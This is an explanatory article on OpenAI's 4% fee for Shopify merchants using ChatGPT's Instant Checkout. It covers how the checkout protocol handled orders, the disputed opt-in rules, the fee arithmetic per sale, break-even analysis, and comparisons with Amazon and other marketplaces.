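# OpenAI's 4% checkout fee for Shopify merchants selling through ChatGPT

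## What was the 4% fee, and what did it apply to?

Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI launched in September 2025, let people in the United States pay for a product without leaving the chat. OpenAI charged the merchant a fee, and the shopper paid nothing extra. For merchants whose online stores run on Shopify, the fee was 4% of each sale completed in the chat, starting on 26 January 2026, on top of what they already paid Shopify. By March, OpenAI was moving shoppers back to merchants' own websites to pay.

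OpenAI, Shopify and Stripe ran the checkout together. OpenAI develops ChatGPT, which more than 700 million people were using each week at launch. Shopify, a Canadian company, supplies software that merchants use to build and run online stores. Shoppers at these stores buy from the merchant rather than from Shopify. Stripe processes payments for online businesses, and OpenAI had been a customer since 2023.

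OpenAI and Stripe wrote the checkout's underlying standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). It defines the messages that pass between an AI assistant and a merchant's computers when someone places an order. They published it openly so that any merchant could build to it, including those that use a payment processor other than Stripe. The industry uses "agentic" to describe software that acts on a person's behalf, but the term overstates what this checkout did, because the shopper still had to confirm every step. *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*, a post from the research firm Forrester, opens with a disclaimer that such shopping is not really agentic yet.

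### One purchase, step by step

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for the best running shoes under $100, an example from OpenAI's launch announcement, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025). ChatGPT shows a selection of products from across the web, as it already could before the launch. In the older version, according to Kahn's *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (2025), the results linked to merchants' websites and the shopper paid there, much as after a Google search. When the results appear, no money has moved, and the merchant has no obligations to anyone and may not even know the shopper exists. Any relationship at this point is between the shopper and OpenAI.

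With Instant Checkout, some of the products also carried a "Buy" button. When a shopper pressed it, ChatGPT sent the merchant's server a request to open a checkout session, naming the item and quantity. The server returned a cart with the price, tax, shipping options and total, plus any warning, such as that the item had sold out. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, the documentation for merchants' developers, gives an example order for a $3.00 item shipped to San Francisco. The merchant's server adds 30 cents of tax, offers standard shipping at $1 or express at $5, and preselects standard, for a total of $4.30. If the shopper chooses express, ChatGPT sends an update and the server recalculates the total. The merchant therefore sets every figure that ChatGPT shows the shopper.

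The shopper then confirms the address and chooses how to pay. ChatGPT subscribers could use the card OpenAI had on file for their subscription; others could enter a card or use Link, Stripe's service for storing payment details. OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request with a maximum amount and an expiry time, but it does not charge the card for the shoes. A payment company converts the request into a token, a string of characters that stands in for the card. Stripe's version of the token works only for one named merchant and one cart total. ChatGPT sends the token to the merchant.

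Money moves only at this point, and it does not pass through OpenAI. The merchant runs its own fraud checks, accepts or declines the order, and charges the customer through its own payment provider. ACP lets merchants choose their provider, but Forrester noted that those on Shopify had to use Shopify Payments, Shopify's in-house service. The merchant's name appears on the customer's card statement, as it would after a purchase on the merchant's site.

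The merchant is also responsible for delivery, returns, customer support and chargebacks (payments that a buyer disputes through the bank). The merchant's server sends order updates to ChatGPT so that the shopper can follow the order in the chat. A buyer whose shoes never arrive has to contact the store, according to Link's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT*, a help page for shoppers.

The merchant is the seller of record, the business legally responsible for the sale, and it calculates and charges the sales tax. OpenAI says it is not the "merchant of record", an equivalent term.

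OpenAI promised merchants that they would keep full control of the customer relationship. This was largely true after an order, since the merchant held the order and the delivery address and dealt with the buyer from then on, but before the order the merchant had much less control than on its own website. Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* (25 May 2026 version) warn merchants that their checkout settings may not carry over to an AI assistant. Examples include the marketing opt-in, with which a shopper agrees to receive a store's promotions, and the handling of abandoned checkouts, which lets a store follow up with people who left before paying. Online stores ordinarily use both to turn visitors into repeat customers. The terms also leave the assistant's operator free to use whatever it collects directly from its users, subject to its own privacy policy.

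OpenAI never handled the purchase money, so the 4% had to reach it another way. Under Shopify's terms, the payment processor collects the fee from the merchant on Shopify's behalf, and Shopify lists the fee for each AI assistant in the merchant's admin pages. If the merchant cancels or refunds the order, it gets that fee back. The merchant therefore formally owes the money to Shopify, although everyone who reported on the 4% described it as a payment to OpenAI. The terms do not cover how Shopify passes the money on. They also date from after the checkout was withdrawn, so the wording in force in January may have been different.

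### From a "small fee" to 4%

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, letting US shoppers buy one item at a time from US sellers on Etsy. It said that over a million Shopify merchants would follow soon, including Glossier, Skims, Spanx and Vuori. Merchants would pay a "small fee" on completed purchases, but neither OpenAI's announcement nor Stripe's gave a percentage. Kahn's report presented the fee as a way to earn money from the many ChatGPT users who pay nothing, at a time when OpenAI was spending many billions of dollars a year more than it took in.

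The million merchants joined in stages. A Shopify spokesperson described an early-access program for a select group, including Steve Madden, in BetaKit's *Shopify merchants to sell directly through OpenAI’s ChatGPT with new partnership*. The wider opening depended on Agentic Storefronts, a service Shopify (2025) announced on 10 December. It supplies merchants' product data to several AI assistants at once, so merchants do not have to build anything for each one, and lets them switch each assistant on or off. BetaKit's *Shopify merchants can now sell products through AI chatbots* quotes Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, on making every store "agent-ready by default".

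Shopify had some reason to hurry. Its president, Harley Finkelstein, had said on a November earnings call that visits to its stores from AI services had grown sevenfold since January, and orders attributed to AI searches elevenfold. The figures, as reported, don't include starting numbers, so they show fast growth but not the size of the business.

The Information, a technology news outlet, published the rate on 21 January 2026, citing a Shopify spokesperson. PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*, the fullest open account of that article, says Shopify would begin making its merchants' products available through the AI assistants' checkouts on Monday 26 January. Two days after The Information's report, OpenAI had not officially confirmed the number, according to InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information*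 (2026). OpenAI later confirmed it to Forrester, whose undated post describes the fee as already in force. The 4% figure therefore rests on statements from both Shopify, which collected the fee, and OpenAI, which earned it.

### Which sales bore the fee

The fee applied only when the shopper paid inside the chat. If ChatGPT recommended a pair of shoes and the shopper followed the link and paid on the merchant's own website, the merchant owed OpenAI nothing, even though ChatGPT had found the product either way. Merchants could therefore get recommendations free and pay only for the convenience of in-chat checkout, as long as shoppers were willing to click through.

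From the same day, Shopify merchants could also sell through checkouts in Google's AI Mode and Gemini and in Microsoft's Copilot. Shopify told The Information that these sales would carry no additional fee for the time being. Merchants still paid the usual card processing costs on all sales, which Forrester estimated brought the total for a ChatGPT sale to roughly 7%.

The 4% rate is known only for Shopify merchants. OpenAI had been charging its "small fee" since September, when Etsy's sellers were the only ones in the program, but it is unknown whether they or Etsy paid the same rate. Forrester said merchants still needed to find out whether OpenAI would charge everyone who enabled the checkout, and whether it would charge them all the same.

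### Did merchants opt in?

Press accounts disagree about whether Shopify merchants had to opt in to the ChatGPT checkout or were enrolled automatically. Choudhary, in *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee*, wrote that merchants could opt out of OpenAI's sales channel, which implies that Shopify had enrolled them automatically. PYMNTS reported instead that checkouts without a fee would be on by default and that merchants would have to opt in to any that charged one. Sagan (2026), in *Shopify merchants face 4% fee on ChatGPT-powered checkouts*, also reported that merchants would have to opt in.

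Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a product can appear in ChatGPT's answers with whether a shopper can pay for it there. Shopify handles these separately. Appearing in answers depends on Shopify Catalog, a database of product information from the stores on its platform. Shopify adds eligible products automatically, and merchants cannot remove them, but they can stop a particular assistant from reading their products there. Shopify has a different control for payment in the chat, called "Direct checkout".

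If a merchant didn't use the ChatGPT checkout, its products would still appear in ChatGPT's answers, with links to its own site. To prevent that in January 2026, it had to contact the AI company or block the web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search and AI services. *Shopify confirms a 4% fee on sales made through ChatGPT* (2026), from Shopifreaks, a newsletter for online sellers, also said that the opt-in applied only to Instant Checkout, not to ordinary results. Shopifreaks saw little reason for merchants to remove themselves from those results, since customers would pay on the merchant's own website.

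Shopify's own pages establish that listing was automatic. Merchants most likely had to opt in to selling at 4%, but the evidence for that is thinner. Shopify's current pages postdate the withdrawal, so they cannot show how the ChatGPT switch was set in January. The evidence for the opt-in is what Shopify told The Information. PYMNTS and Sagan both drew on that article, so the three reports amount to one source, though a good one because Shopify controlled the switch. Choudhary's wording may simply reflect that merchants could turn each assistant off. If selling did require an opt-in, a merchant who did nothing in January had its products in ChatGPT's answers and owed OpenAI no fee.

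AI CERTs' *ChatGPT Shopify Sales*, a page from a company that sells professional certificates, describes a 30-day free trial that began with a merchant's first qualifying order. Merchants who did not opt in afterwards would lose the checkout. If this account is right, it would explain why some observers saw automatic enrollment and others an opt-in. Shopify's terms allow trial periods in general but do not mention this one, and the page is too weak a source to settle the matter.

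Shopify's March 2026 default did not enroll merchants in the 4% checkout, though its email to them seemed to say so. The email said that ChatGPT would "launch by default for your store" and that buyers could complete purchases inside ChatGPT. Shopify then explained, in Digiday's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts*, that buyers would typically pay on the merchant's own storefront, either in a browser window within the ChatGPT mobile app or in a separate tab on a computer. It now called the earlier checkout, which carried the fee, a pilot.

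## What did a merchant pay on each sale?

On a $100 order paid for inside ChatGPT, a Shopify merchant paid $4.00 to OpenAI and $3.20 for card processing, or 7.2% of the sale. On a $20 order, the merchant paid $1.68 in total, or 8.4% of the sale.

The processing figures assume a rate of 2.9% of the order plus $0.30, which Forrester describes as common for Shopify Payments. The 30 cents is a larger share of smaller orders. It is 0.3% of a $100 order, 1.5% of a $20 order and 3% of a $10 order. OpenAI's fee had no fixed part, so it was 4% of an order of any size.

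| Order | OpenAI fee (4%) | Processing (2.9% + $0.30) | Total | Share of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.40 | $0.59 | $0.99 | 9.9% |
| $20 | $0.80 | $0.88 | $1.68 | 8.4% |
| $50 | $2.00 | $1.75 | $3.75 | 7.5% |
| $100 | $4.00 | $3.20 | $7.20 | 7.2% |
| $300 | $12.00 | $9.00 | $21.00 | 7.0% |

The merchant would have paid the processing fee on its own website too, so selling in the chat raised the charges on a $100 order from $3.20 to $7.20. Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, a payments consultancy, defended the 4% to Choudhary as broadly in line with what smaller US merchants already pay for card processing. The two fees are roughly similar in size, but merchants paid the 4% on top of card processing. Jones also pointed to Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in installments. It charged its early US merchants even more and justified the price by promising extra sales. This is the better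 argument for OpenAI's fee, and it depends on how many extra sales the checkout brought in.

The cost per sale should exclude the Shopify subscription, because a merchant pays that monthly fee regardless of how many items it sells. The choice of plan can change the processing rate, though. Lagonsin (2026), in *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout*, notes that the final cost varied with the merchant's plan and payment arrangements.

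The examples above treat $100 as everything the shopper paid. AI CERTs, a weak source, describes the 4% as applying to the item price, shipping and tax together. If so, on a $100 pair of shoes with $8 shipping and $8 sales tax, the merchant would have paid a $4.64 fee, including $0.32 on sales tax that had to go to the state. In its terms, Shopify refers only to a fee "on transactions" and does not specify which amounts it applies to. The terms also make the merchant liable for any tax on the fee itself.

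### Did some merchants pay another 2%?

Forrester found that the ChatGPT checkout required Shopify Payments, and *Agentic Commerce on Shopify*, a guide from the digital commerce agency CQL, lists the same requirement. Shopify told the retail news site Modern Retail that Shopify Payments had powered the Instant Checkout pilot. Shopify's surcharge for merchants who don't use Shopify Payments therefore seems not to have applied, although Shopifreaks reported that merchants with an outside payment processor would pay a further 2%, and AI CERTs added 2% to its own $100 example to reach $9.20.

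A ChatGPT sale therefore should not have incurred the surcharge. The AI CERTs example is inconsistent because it includes both a fee for using Shopify Payments and the surcharge for not using it.

CQL lists the Google and Microsoft checkouts as working with any processor, so Shopify's 2% surcharge could have applied there. If a merchant's outside processor also charged 2.9% plus $0.30, and Shopify applied the surcharge as usual, a $100 sale would have cost that merchant $5.20 in Copilot and $7.20 in ChatGPT, a gap of $2. For a merchant already on Shopify Payments, the gap would have been $4. The first merchant would also have had to start using Shopify Payments to sell in ChatGPT.

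### Collection and refunds

The fee clauses described here come from the 6 October 2026 version of Shopify's Agentic Storefronts terms and are the same in the May and July versions. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that Shopify had updated its terms by March, when it emailed merchants a link to them.

The terms contain no percentages, but they make the fees listed in the store's admin pages part of the contract. AI CERTs says the fee was deducted from the merchant's payout. If so, a $100 order would have left the merchant $92.80 before the cost of the goods.

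When a merchant gets the assistant's fee back on a cancelled or refunded order, it also recovers any tax on that fee, but not the processing fee. On a refunded $100 order, the merchant would recover the $4.00 assistant's fee and lose the $3.20 processing fee. Jackson (2025), in *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI had promised at launch to refund its own fee if the buyer returned the product, so the fee refund very probably applied in January as well.

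Returns still made the channel more expensive, because the merchant had to recover the processing fees lost on returns from the orders that buyers kept. If a merchant takes 100 orders of $100 and buyers return 20, it pays $320 for processing, or $4.00 for each of the 80 orders kept. Adding OpenAI's $4.00 fee brings the total cost per kept order to $8.00. Shopifreaks suspected, without figures to support it, that ChatGPT purchases might have a higher return rate because shoppers would rely on the assistant instead of doing their own research.

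According to AI CERTs, the merchant did not get OpenAI's fee back after a chargeback. This is consistent with the terms, which let Shopify keep the fee on any transaction that is not "cancelled or refunded". But the terms do not mention chargebacks, so it is unclear whether one counts as a refund.

### Was there a free trial?

CQL's guide also lists the 30-day free trial that AI CERTs described. Shopify's terms give no length for a trial and leave the details to the admin pages, but they limit merchants to one trial per assistant. A merchant who turns an assistant off after the trial ends and later turns it back on does not get another trial.

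The 30-day figure is probably correct but unconfirmed. CQL and AI CERTs may both have taken it from the same Shopify help page, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

If the trial worked as described, many of the merchants who joined in January may have paid the 4% on very few orders, or on none. The 30 days began with the first qualifying order, so a merchant who joined at the wider opening on 26 January and made a sale that day would have paid OpenAI nothing until 25 February. According to Modern Retail, The Information reported in early March that OpenAI was scaling the checkout back.

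### When did the fee pay for itself?

Merchants paid the 4% fee even on sales they would have made without the checkout, so they gained only if it brought in enough additional sales.

A merchant that sold 100 orders of $100 each through the checkout paid OpenAI $400, because the 4% fee applied to every order. If the merchant's margin was 30%, it earned $30 on each order before the fee. Only incremental orders, which it would not otherwise have had, added to its earnings, since it would have earned the same $30 on each of the others through its own website. It therefore needed just over 13 incremental orders ($400 ÷ $30) to cover the fee. With a 10% margin, each incremental order added only $10, and the merchant needed 40.

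In general, let *g* be the margin before OpenAI's fee, *f* the fee and *s* the share of ChatGPT sales that are incremental, all as fractions. For each dollar sold through the checkout, the merchant gains *s* × *g* from incremental sales and pays *f*:

gain per dollar sold = *s* × *g* − *f*

The gain is positive only if *s* is larger than *f* ÷ *g*.

| Margin before the fee | Margin after the fee | Incremental share needed to break even |
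|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 8% |
| 30% | 26% | 13% |
| 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 10% | 6% | 40% |
| 5% | 1% | 80% |

A merchant with a 4% margin before the fee would break even only if every ChatGPT sale were one it would not otherwise have made. With a lower margin, the merchant would lose money even on sales to new customers.

The margin in this formula is the price minus the costs the merchant pays only because the sale happened, such as goods, shipping and card processing. Rent and salaries don't count, because one more sale doesn't change them.

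A merchant who declined the checkout still appeared in ChatGPT's answers, with a free link to its own site, so the 4% fee bought only the extra orders that came from making payment easier. An order from a customer who discovered the store through ChatGPT was not incremental if they would have clicked the link and paid on the merchant's site. OpenAI's case for the fee, as Jackson quotes it, was that the checkout "makes conversion faster and more likely". For a merchant with a 30% margin to break even, the checkout had to turn what would have been about 87 orders through the link into 100. With a 10% margin, it had to turn 60 into 100, which is a lot to expect from saving shoppers a few steps.

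TBPN Digest's *ChatGPT launches 4% checkout fee and $60 CPM ads* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, mentions that the wallet brand Ridge saw visitors from ChatGPT buy more often than typical visitors. That doesn't show that the checkout produced extra sales, because people who arrive knowing what they want are likely to buy whether they pay in ChatGPT or on the merchant's site. The summary also raises the possibility that OpenAI could prompt shoppers who were about to click through to pay in the chat instead. That would increase the number of orders subject to the fee and lower the share of them that the merchant wouldn't have received otherwise.

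The formula also assumes that the orders it compares are alike. At launch the checkout handled only one item at a time, so if a shopper would have bought both shoes and socks on the merchant's site, the merchant lost the margin on the socks as well as paying the fee. The formula also leaves out the added margin when a new customer later buys directly from the store, with no further payment to OpenAI. Finally, it leaves out the cost of preparing product data for AI assistants, which Forrester expected to add to merchants' expenses but could not yet quantify.

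Some of the LinkedIn users whom InternetRetailing quoted argued that merchants should compare the 4% with what they spend to acquire a customer. If a merchant would otherwise have paid $10 in advertising to win a $100 order, getting that order through ChatGPT for $4 saves $6, even though the merchant would have made the sale anyway. This is a good argument for appearing in ChatGPT but a weaker one for paying the fee, because the free link could have saved the same advertising money.

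A merchant could have estimated *s* by switching the checkout on and off in alternate weeks and comparing total orders across all its channels. ChatGPT orders alone would not have been enough, because they include sales moved from the merchant's own site. Small stores would have struggled to get a clear result because they had few orders. A merchant that switched the checkout off after the trial would also have lost any claim to another free period.

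### Merchants with thin margins

The most common complaint was that 4% was too much for merchants who keep little of each sale. InternetRetailing found LinkedIn users calling the fee "steep", including one who said it was steep for retailers with thin margins. Lagonsin expected smaller merchants to hold off until they saw steady sales from AI assistants. EMARKETER, a market research firm, argued in its briefing *ChatGPT to charge 4% fee for sales* that the extra cost could put merchants off, particularly because Google and Microsoft charged nothing extra.

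The complaint is justified for low-margin goods. On a sale it would have made anyway, a merchant with a 10% margin gave up 40% of its profit, while one with a 50% margin gave up 8%. Forrester advised merchants to build the cost into their prices or keep products with minimal markup out of AI assistants. To keep the same amount from a $100 item after both charges, a merchant would have had to raise the price to about $104.30, and shoppers could still have found it for $100 on the merchant's own site unless the merchant raised the price there too.

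TBPN Digest makes the stronger claim that the fee could threaten whole businesses because most Shopify merchants have net margins of 3% to 8%. It gives no source for that range, and net margin is the wrong measure because it subtracts rent, salaries and other costs that one more sale does not change. A store with a net margin of 5% might earn 30% on an additional order.

The fee also applied only to sales made in the chat. If a store with a 5% net margin made 2% of its sales there, and would have made all of those sales anyway, the fee would have cost it 0.08% of revenue and left a net margin of 4.92%. The fee would have endangered the whole business only if a large part of its existing sales had moved to ChatGPT.

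Merchants could leave the checkout off and keep the free links, which was usually the better choice for those with thin margins. TBPN Digest also says, incorrectly, that the fee was obligatory and that merchants had no control over the feature.

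## How did the fee compare with what Amazon charges sellers?

For most products, merchants paid about half as much in fees on a ChatGPT sale as on the same sale on Amazon. On a $100 pair of shoes, Amazon keeps $15, while a Shopify merchant selling in ChatGPT paid $7.20 for OpenAI's fee and card processing. Commentators often made the gap look wider by comparing the 4% alone with Amazon's 15% or by including advertising costs only for Amazon. For some products, including cheap clothing and very expensive watches, Amazon was cheaper.

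### What Amazon charges

Independent sellers account for more than 60% of sales in Amazon's store. Amazon requires them to buy a selling plan and pay a referral fee on each sale. Many also pay Amazon for delivery and advertising.

Amazon's selling plan costs either $0.99 per item sold or $39.99 a month. The comparisons below leave out the monthly plan and the Shopify subscription because their prices don't depend on how much the seller sells.

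The referral fee is a percentage of each sale that varies by product. Amazon's *Pricing* lists 15% for shoes, toys, home goods, sports equipment and most other categories. The rate is 8% for computers and consumer electronics, 12% for car parts, and 45% for accessories for Amazon's own devices. In some categories the rate also depends on the item's price. For clothing, it is 5% for items up to $15, 10% for items above $15 and up to $20, and 17% for items above $20. For jewelry, Amazon takes 20% of the first $250 and 5% of the rest. Most categories have a minimum fee of $0.30 per item. In *Update to U.S. Referral and Fulfillment by Amazon fees for 2026*, Amazon's head of seller services, Mehta (2025), announced higher delivery fees for 2026 but mentioned no rise in referral fees, so the same rates very probably applied in January.

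The referral fee appears to cover card processing, although Amazon doesn't say so outright. Amazon collects the buyer's payment, and in its worked example for a seller on the monthly plan, it subtracts only the referral fee from the price and shipping, then deposits the rest. By contrast, Amazon charges separate service, delivery and processing fees for Buy with Prime, a checkout and delivery service that merchants can add to their own websites. Amazon's 15% should therefore be compared with OpenAI's fee plus card processing.

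Refunds cost sellers about the same in both places. When a seller refunds a buyer, Amazon keeps 20% of the referral fee, up to $5, and returns the rest. On the $100 shoes it would keep $3.00. A ChatGPT merchant got the 4% fee back but not the $3.20 processing fee.

Amazon's delivery service, Fulfillment by Amazon (FBA), is optional. Sellers who use it send their stock to Amazon's warehouses, and Amazon stores it, packs and ships each order, and handles returns and customer service. The delivery fee depends mainly on an item's size and weight. In *Fuel and logistics-related surcharge*, Amazon announced an extra 3.5% on these fees from 17 April 2026, which it expected to average $0.17 per unit in the United States. That implies an average delivery fee of about $4.86 before the surcharge, which is 24% of the price of a $20 product and 7% of the price of a $70 one.

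Sellers can also bid for advertising space in Amazon's search results and pay each time a shopper clicks. Amazon describes this as optional too, but Marketplace Pulse, an e-commerce research firm, considers it unavoidable in practice because products are hard to find without it. The firm analyzed a sample of sellers' accounts and found that a typical seller paid 15% of revenue in referral fees, 20–35% for FBA including storage, and up to 15% for advertising, according to EcommerceBytes' *Report Says Amazon Takes Half of Seller Revenue* (2023). The firm's founder, Kaziukėnas, wrote in *Amazon Takes a 50% Cut of Sellers' Revenue* that a few sellers paid 60% or 70% in total. Amazon's share was about a third in 2016, according to Marketplace Pulse figures cited by Fortune (2025).

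The 50% figure is probably too high as an average for all sales. Fortune reports that Amazon earned more than $150 billion from seller fees in 2024. According to Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics*, sellers spent another $56.2 billion on Amazon advertising that year, and independent sellers' sales totaled an estimated $575 billion. If the sales estimate is for about the same year, Amazon took around 36% of those sales overall. Both figures can be right, because a seller of $20 goods who uses FBA and advertises heavily could easily pay half, while sellers of more expensive goods bring the average down.

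Either way, much of Amazon's total pays for delivery, which a merchant selling through ChatGPT had to arrange and pay for separately. Comparing Amazon's 50% with OpenAI's 4% is therefore misleading.

Amazon responds to such totals by saying that sellers can ship orders themselves, and that more than 60% of US-based sellers did so for some or all of their orders. This shows that FBA is optional, but it doesn't show how much sellers depend on it, because the 60% would include a seller who shipped only one order in a thousand.

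### What the commentators compared

Max Sinclair called the 4% "a bargain" compared with Amazon's referral fees of 8–15%, according to ChannelX's *OpenAI’s 4% ChatGPT checkout fee signals a shift in agentic commerce*. Sinclair runs Azoma, a company that helps brands appear in AI assistants' answers, so he has an interest in merchants taking ChatGPT seriously as a place to sell. The comparison also overstates the difference, because Amazon's percentage covers card processing and the 4% does not.

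In a Forrester post on the fee, analyst Emily Pfeiffer added card processing to the 4% and described the resulting 7% as "about half of Amazon's cut". This is a good short summary for a product with a 15% referral fee, but it counts only that fee as Amazon's cut and leaves out advertising and delivery.

Marketplace Pulse claimed the largest difference, comparing the same 7% with 25–30% on Amazon, a figure that includes advertising as well as the referral fee. According to Mass Market Retailers' *OpenAI introduces 4% fee on e-commerce sales*, The Information also judged the 4% lower than what merchants pay on Amazon and TikTok, and thought the low initial cost might encourage some merchants to try selling through an assistant.

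The fees differ widely between products, which none of these comparisons show. The table below compares Amazon's referral fee with the full cost of selling through ChatGPT, which is 4% for OpenAI plus 2.9% and $0.30 for processing. It assumes free shipping and ignores sales tax.

| Product | Amazon's referral fee | Cost in ChatGPT | Cheaper for the merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 shampoo | $0.80 | $0.99 | Amazon |
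| $15 T-shirt | $0.75 | $1.34 | Amazon |
| $50 dress | $8.50 | $3.75 | ChatGPT |
| $100 shoes | $15.00 | $7.20 | ChatGPT |
| $1,000 laptop | $80.00 | $69.30 | ChatGPT |
| $7,000 watch | $405.00 | $483.30 | Amazon |

Among the items in the table, selling through ChatGPT saved the merchant the largest share of the price on the dress, because Amazon charges 17% on clothing above $20. The gap was wider still for jewelry up to $250, where Amazon takes 20%. On a laptop, the merchant saved only about 1% of the price. Amazon was cheaper for the T-shirt and the shampoo because it has low rates for inexpensive goods in those categories, while the fixed 30-cent processing fee on ChatGPT sales is a large share of a small order. Amazon was also cheaper for the watch because it takes only 3% of the part of the price above $1,500.

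### Reworking the $1 million example

Marketplace Pulse illustrated its claim with a seller with $1 million in annual sales. On Amazon, this seller pays $150,000 in referral fees and another $100,000 to $150,000 for advertising. Through ChatGPT, the seller would pay $40,000 for OpenAI's 4% fee and $29,000 for payment processing at 2.9%, or $69,000 in total, on the same sales.

The $69,000 leaves out the fixed $0.30 charge on each order. Elsewhere in the same article, Marketplace Pulse assumes an average order of $70. At that size, $1 million in sales is about 14,300 orders, so the fixed charge adds roughly $4,300 and brings the ChatGPT total to about $73,300. With an average order of $20, there would be 50,000 orders and the total would be $84,000.

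That correction is small. The choice of which costs to include matters much more, as the next table shows for $1 million in sales from one-item orders of $70 each.

| Costs counted | ChatGPT | Amazon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 4% against the 15% referral fee | $40,000 | $150,000 | $110,000 |
| Card processing included on both sides | $73,300 | $150,000 | $76,700 |
| Processing, plus advertising on Amazon only | $73,300 | $250,000–300,000 | $176,700–226,700 |
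| Processing, plus equal advertising on both sides | $173,300–223,300 | $250,000–300,000 | $76,700 |
| Processing, plus delivery at $4.86 an order on both sides | $142,700 | $219,400 | $76,700 |
| Processing, plus delivery at $8 for ChatGPT orders and $4.86 on Amazon | $187,600 | $219,400 | $31,800 |

After selling fees and payment processing, but before other costs, the merchant keeps $76,700 more by selling through ChatGPT than through Amazon, or 7.7% of sales. Costs that are the same on both channels don't change that difference.

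Advertising is harder to compare fairly. Marketplace Pulse had a good reason to count it only for Amazon, since in January OpenAI had only announced a test of advertising in ChatGPT and merchants could not yet buy it. But the example therefore assumes that ChatGPT would send a merchant $1 million in orders without any advertising. If it sent $100,000, the merchant would have to find the other $900,000 elsewhere, probably by advertising. The more customers ChatGPT supplied without advertising, the closer the merchant would come to the larger savings in the third row.

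The advertising estimate is also on the high side. The $1 million example uses 10% of sales as the minimum spent on Amazon advertising, but Marketplace Pulse's earlier analysis found that a typical seller spent *up to* 15%. The firm's own totals, $56.2 billion of advertising on $575 billion of sales, come to just under 10%. Some of that advertising money may not have come from marketplace sellers, because Amazon's advertising business also includes commercials on streaming video, as Fortune notes.

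Delivery could cost more than the merchant saved on fees. On a $70 order, the merchant paid $5.13 through ChatGPT and would have paid a $10.50 referral fee on Amazon, so the savings would disappear if shipping the ChatGPT order cost $5.37 more than Amazon's delivery fee. That could happen to a small store that pays ordinary carrier prices. Amazon says Fulfillment by Amazon (FBA) costs on average 70% less per unit than the two-day services of other major US carriers, but many stores do not use such fast, expensive shipping. A ChatGPT merchant could also choose a slower service or charge the shopper for delivery.

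Merchants selling in ChatGPT could still use Amazon's warehouses, because Amazon also delivers orders that sellers receive elsewhere. It charges for this under a separate service, Multi-Channel Fulfillment, so the average FBA fee is only a rough guide to the price. The example in the table is also rough because the $4.86 is an average across everything that US sellers send through FBA, and a $70 item may well be bigger and heavier than most.

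### Is Amazon the right yardstick?

A lower fee helps a merchant little if it makes few sales. Suppose a $70 product costs $40 to buy and deliver. An Amazon seller keeps $19.50 from each order after the referral fee, and a ChatGPT merchant would have kept $24.87. The merchant would have needed about 78 ChatGPT orders to earn as much as from 100 Amazon orders. If the Amazon seller also spends 10% of sales on advertising, the merchant would have needed about 50 orders, or about 36 if the seller spends 15%.

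No evidence available in January suggested that ChatGPT could do this for an ordinary store. According to Marketplace Pulse, Northbeam, which tracks online stores' traffic, found that AI search accounted for 0.15% of visits to its clients' websites at the end of 2025, 15 times the earlier share. Marketplace Pulse estimated that ChatGPT's potential sales were less than 1% of what independent sellers sell on Amazon.

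ChatGPT's shoppers were also younger than average. In a December 2025 survey by Forrester, 36% of US online adults under 30 had used ChatGPT in the past month to search for products they wanted to buy, compared with 11% of those aged 50 and over. The survey does not show how many would have paid in the chat, but a store selling to people in their twenties still had more reason to try the checkout than one selling to people over 50. Pfeiffer similarly warned that ChatGPT and Amazon might attract completely different shoppers, and said merchants should work out the profit from each separately.

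A merchant could sell through both Amazon and ChatGPT. For a store already on Amazon, ChatGPT could add a few orders at a better margin. Merchants can use the comparison with Amazon to decide where to look for customers.

The comparison with Amazon's higher fee is much less useful for deciding whether to turn on the ChatGPT checkout. Sellers must pay Amazon's referral fee to sell in its store at all, whereas a merchant could turn down the 4% fee and keep ChatGPT's free link. On a $70 order, a sale through that link cost the merchant $2.33, compared with $5.13 for a sale in the chat.

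#### Would the price have stayed at 4%?

New marketplaces often start with low fees to attract sellers and raise them later. For example, TikTok Shop, the store inside the video app TikTok, originally charged US sellers 2% plus $0.30 per order, then announced increases to 6% and later 8%, according to Tech.co's *This Year, TikTok Shop Is Hiking Its US Seller Fees*. In Britain, it raised its fee from 5% to 9%. Ecommerce News' *TikTok Shop increases seller fees in the UK* describes the original 5% as a low rate meant to bring in sellers.

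Amazon's typical referral fee stayed at 15% for over a decade, but selling there became more expensive because, by Marketplace Pulse's account, delivery fees rose and advertising became harder to avoid. OpenAI could similarly have kept the 4% fee and earned more from merchants through advertising. EMARKETER thought ChatGPT's price advantage over Amazon and Walmart might shrink as its advertising business grew. Marketplace Pulse was more hopeful because OpenAI had promised to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, which would let merchants appear in those answers without paying. But it said it did not know whether this promise would produce a different kind of marketplace or eventually the same kind as Amazon's.

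OpenAI announced no plan to raise the fee, and it began withdrawing the checkout before anyone could see whether it would. But a merchant deciding in January whether to invest in selling through ChatGPT had good reason not to count on the fee staying at 4% for years.

### Other marketplaces

Amazon is one of the more expensive marketplaces, so comparing the fee only with Amazon makes ChatGPT look unusually cheap. The table shows what a seller pays on a $70 order elsewhere, again excluding subscriptions, delivery and optional advertising.

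| Where the shopper pays | Fees on a $70 order | Share of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's own Shopify website | $2.33 | 3.3% |
| Google's or Microsoft's AI checkout | $2.33 | 3.3% |
| TikTok Shop, at 6% | $4.20 | 6.0% |
| ChatGPT | $5.13 | 7.3% |
| Etsy | $7.10 | 10.1% |
| Walmart, at 15% | $10.50 | 15.0% |
| Amazon, at 15% | $10.50 | 15.0% |

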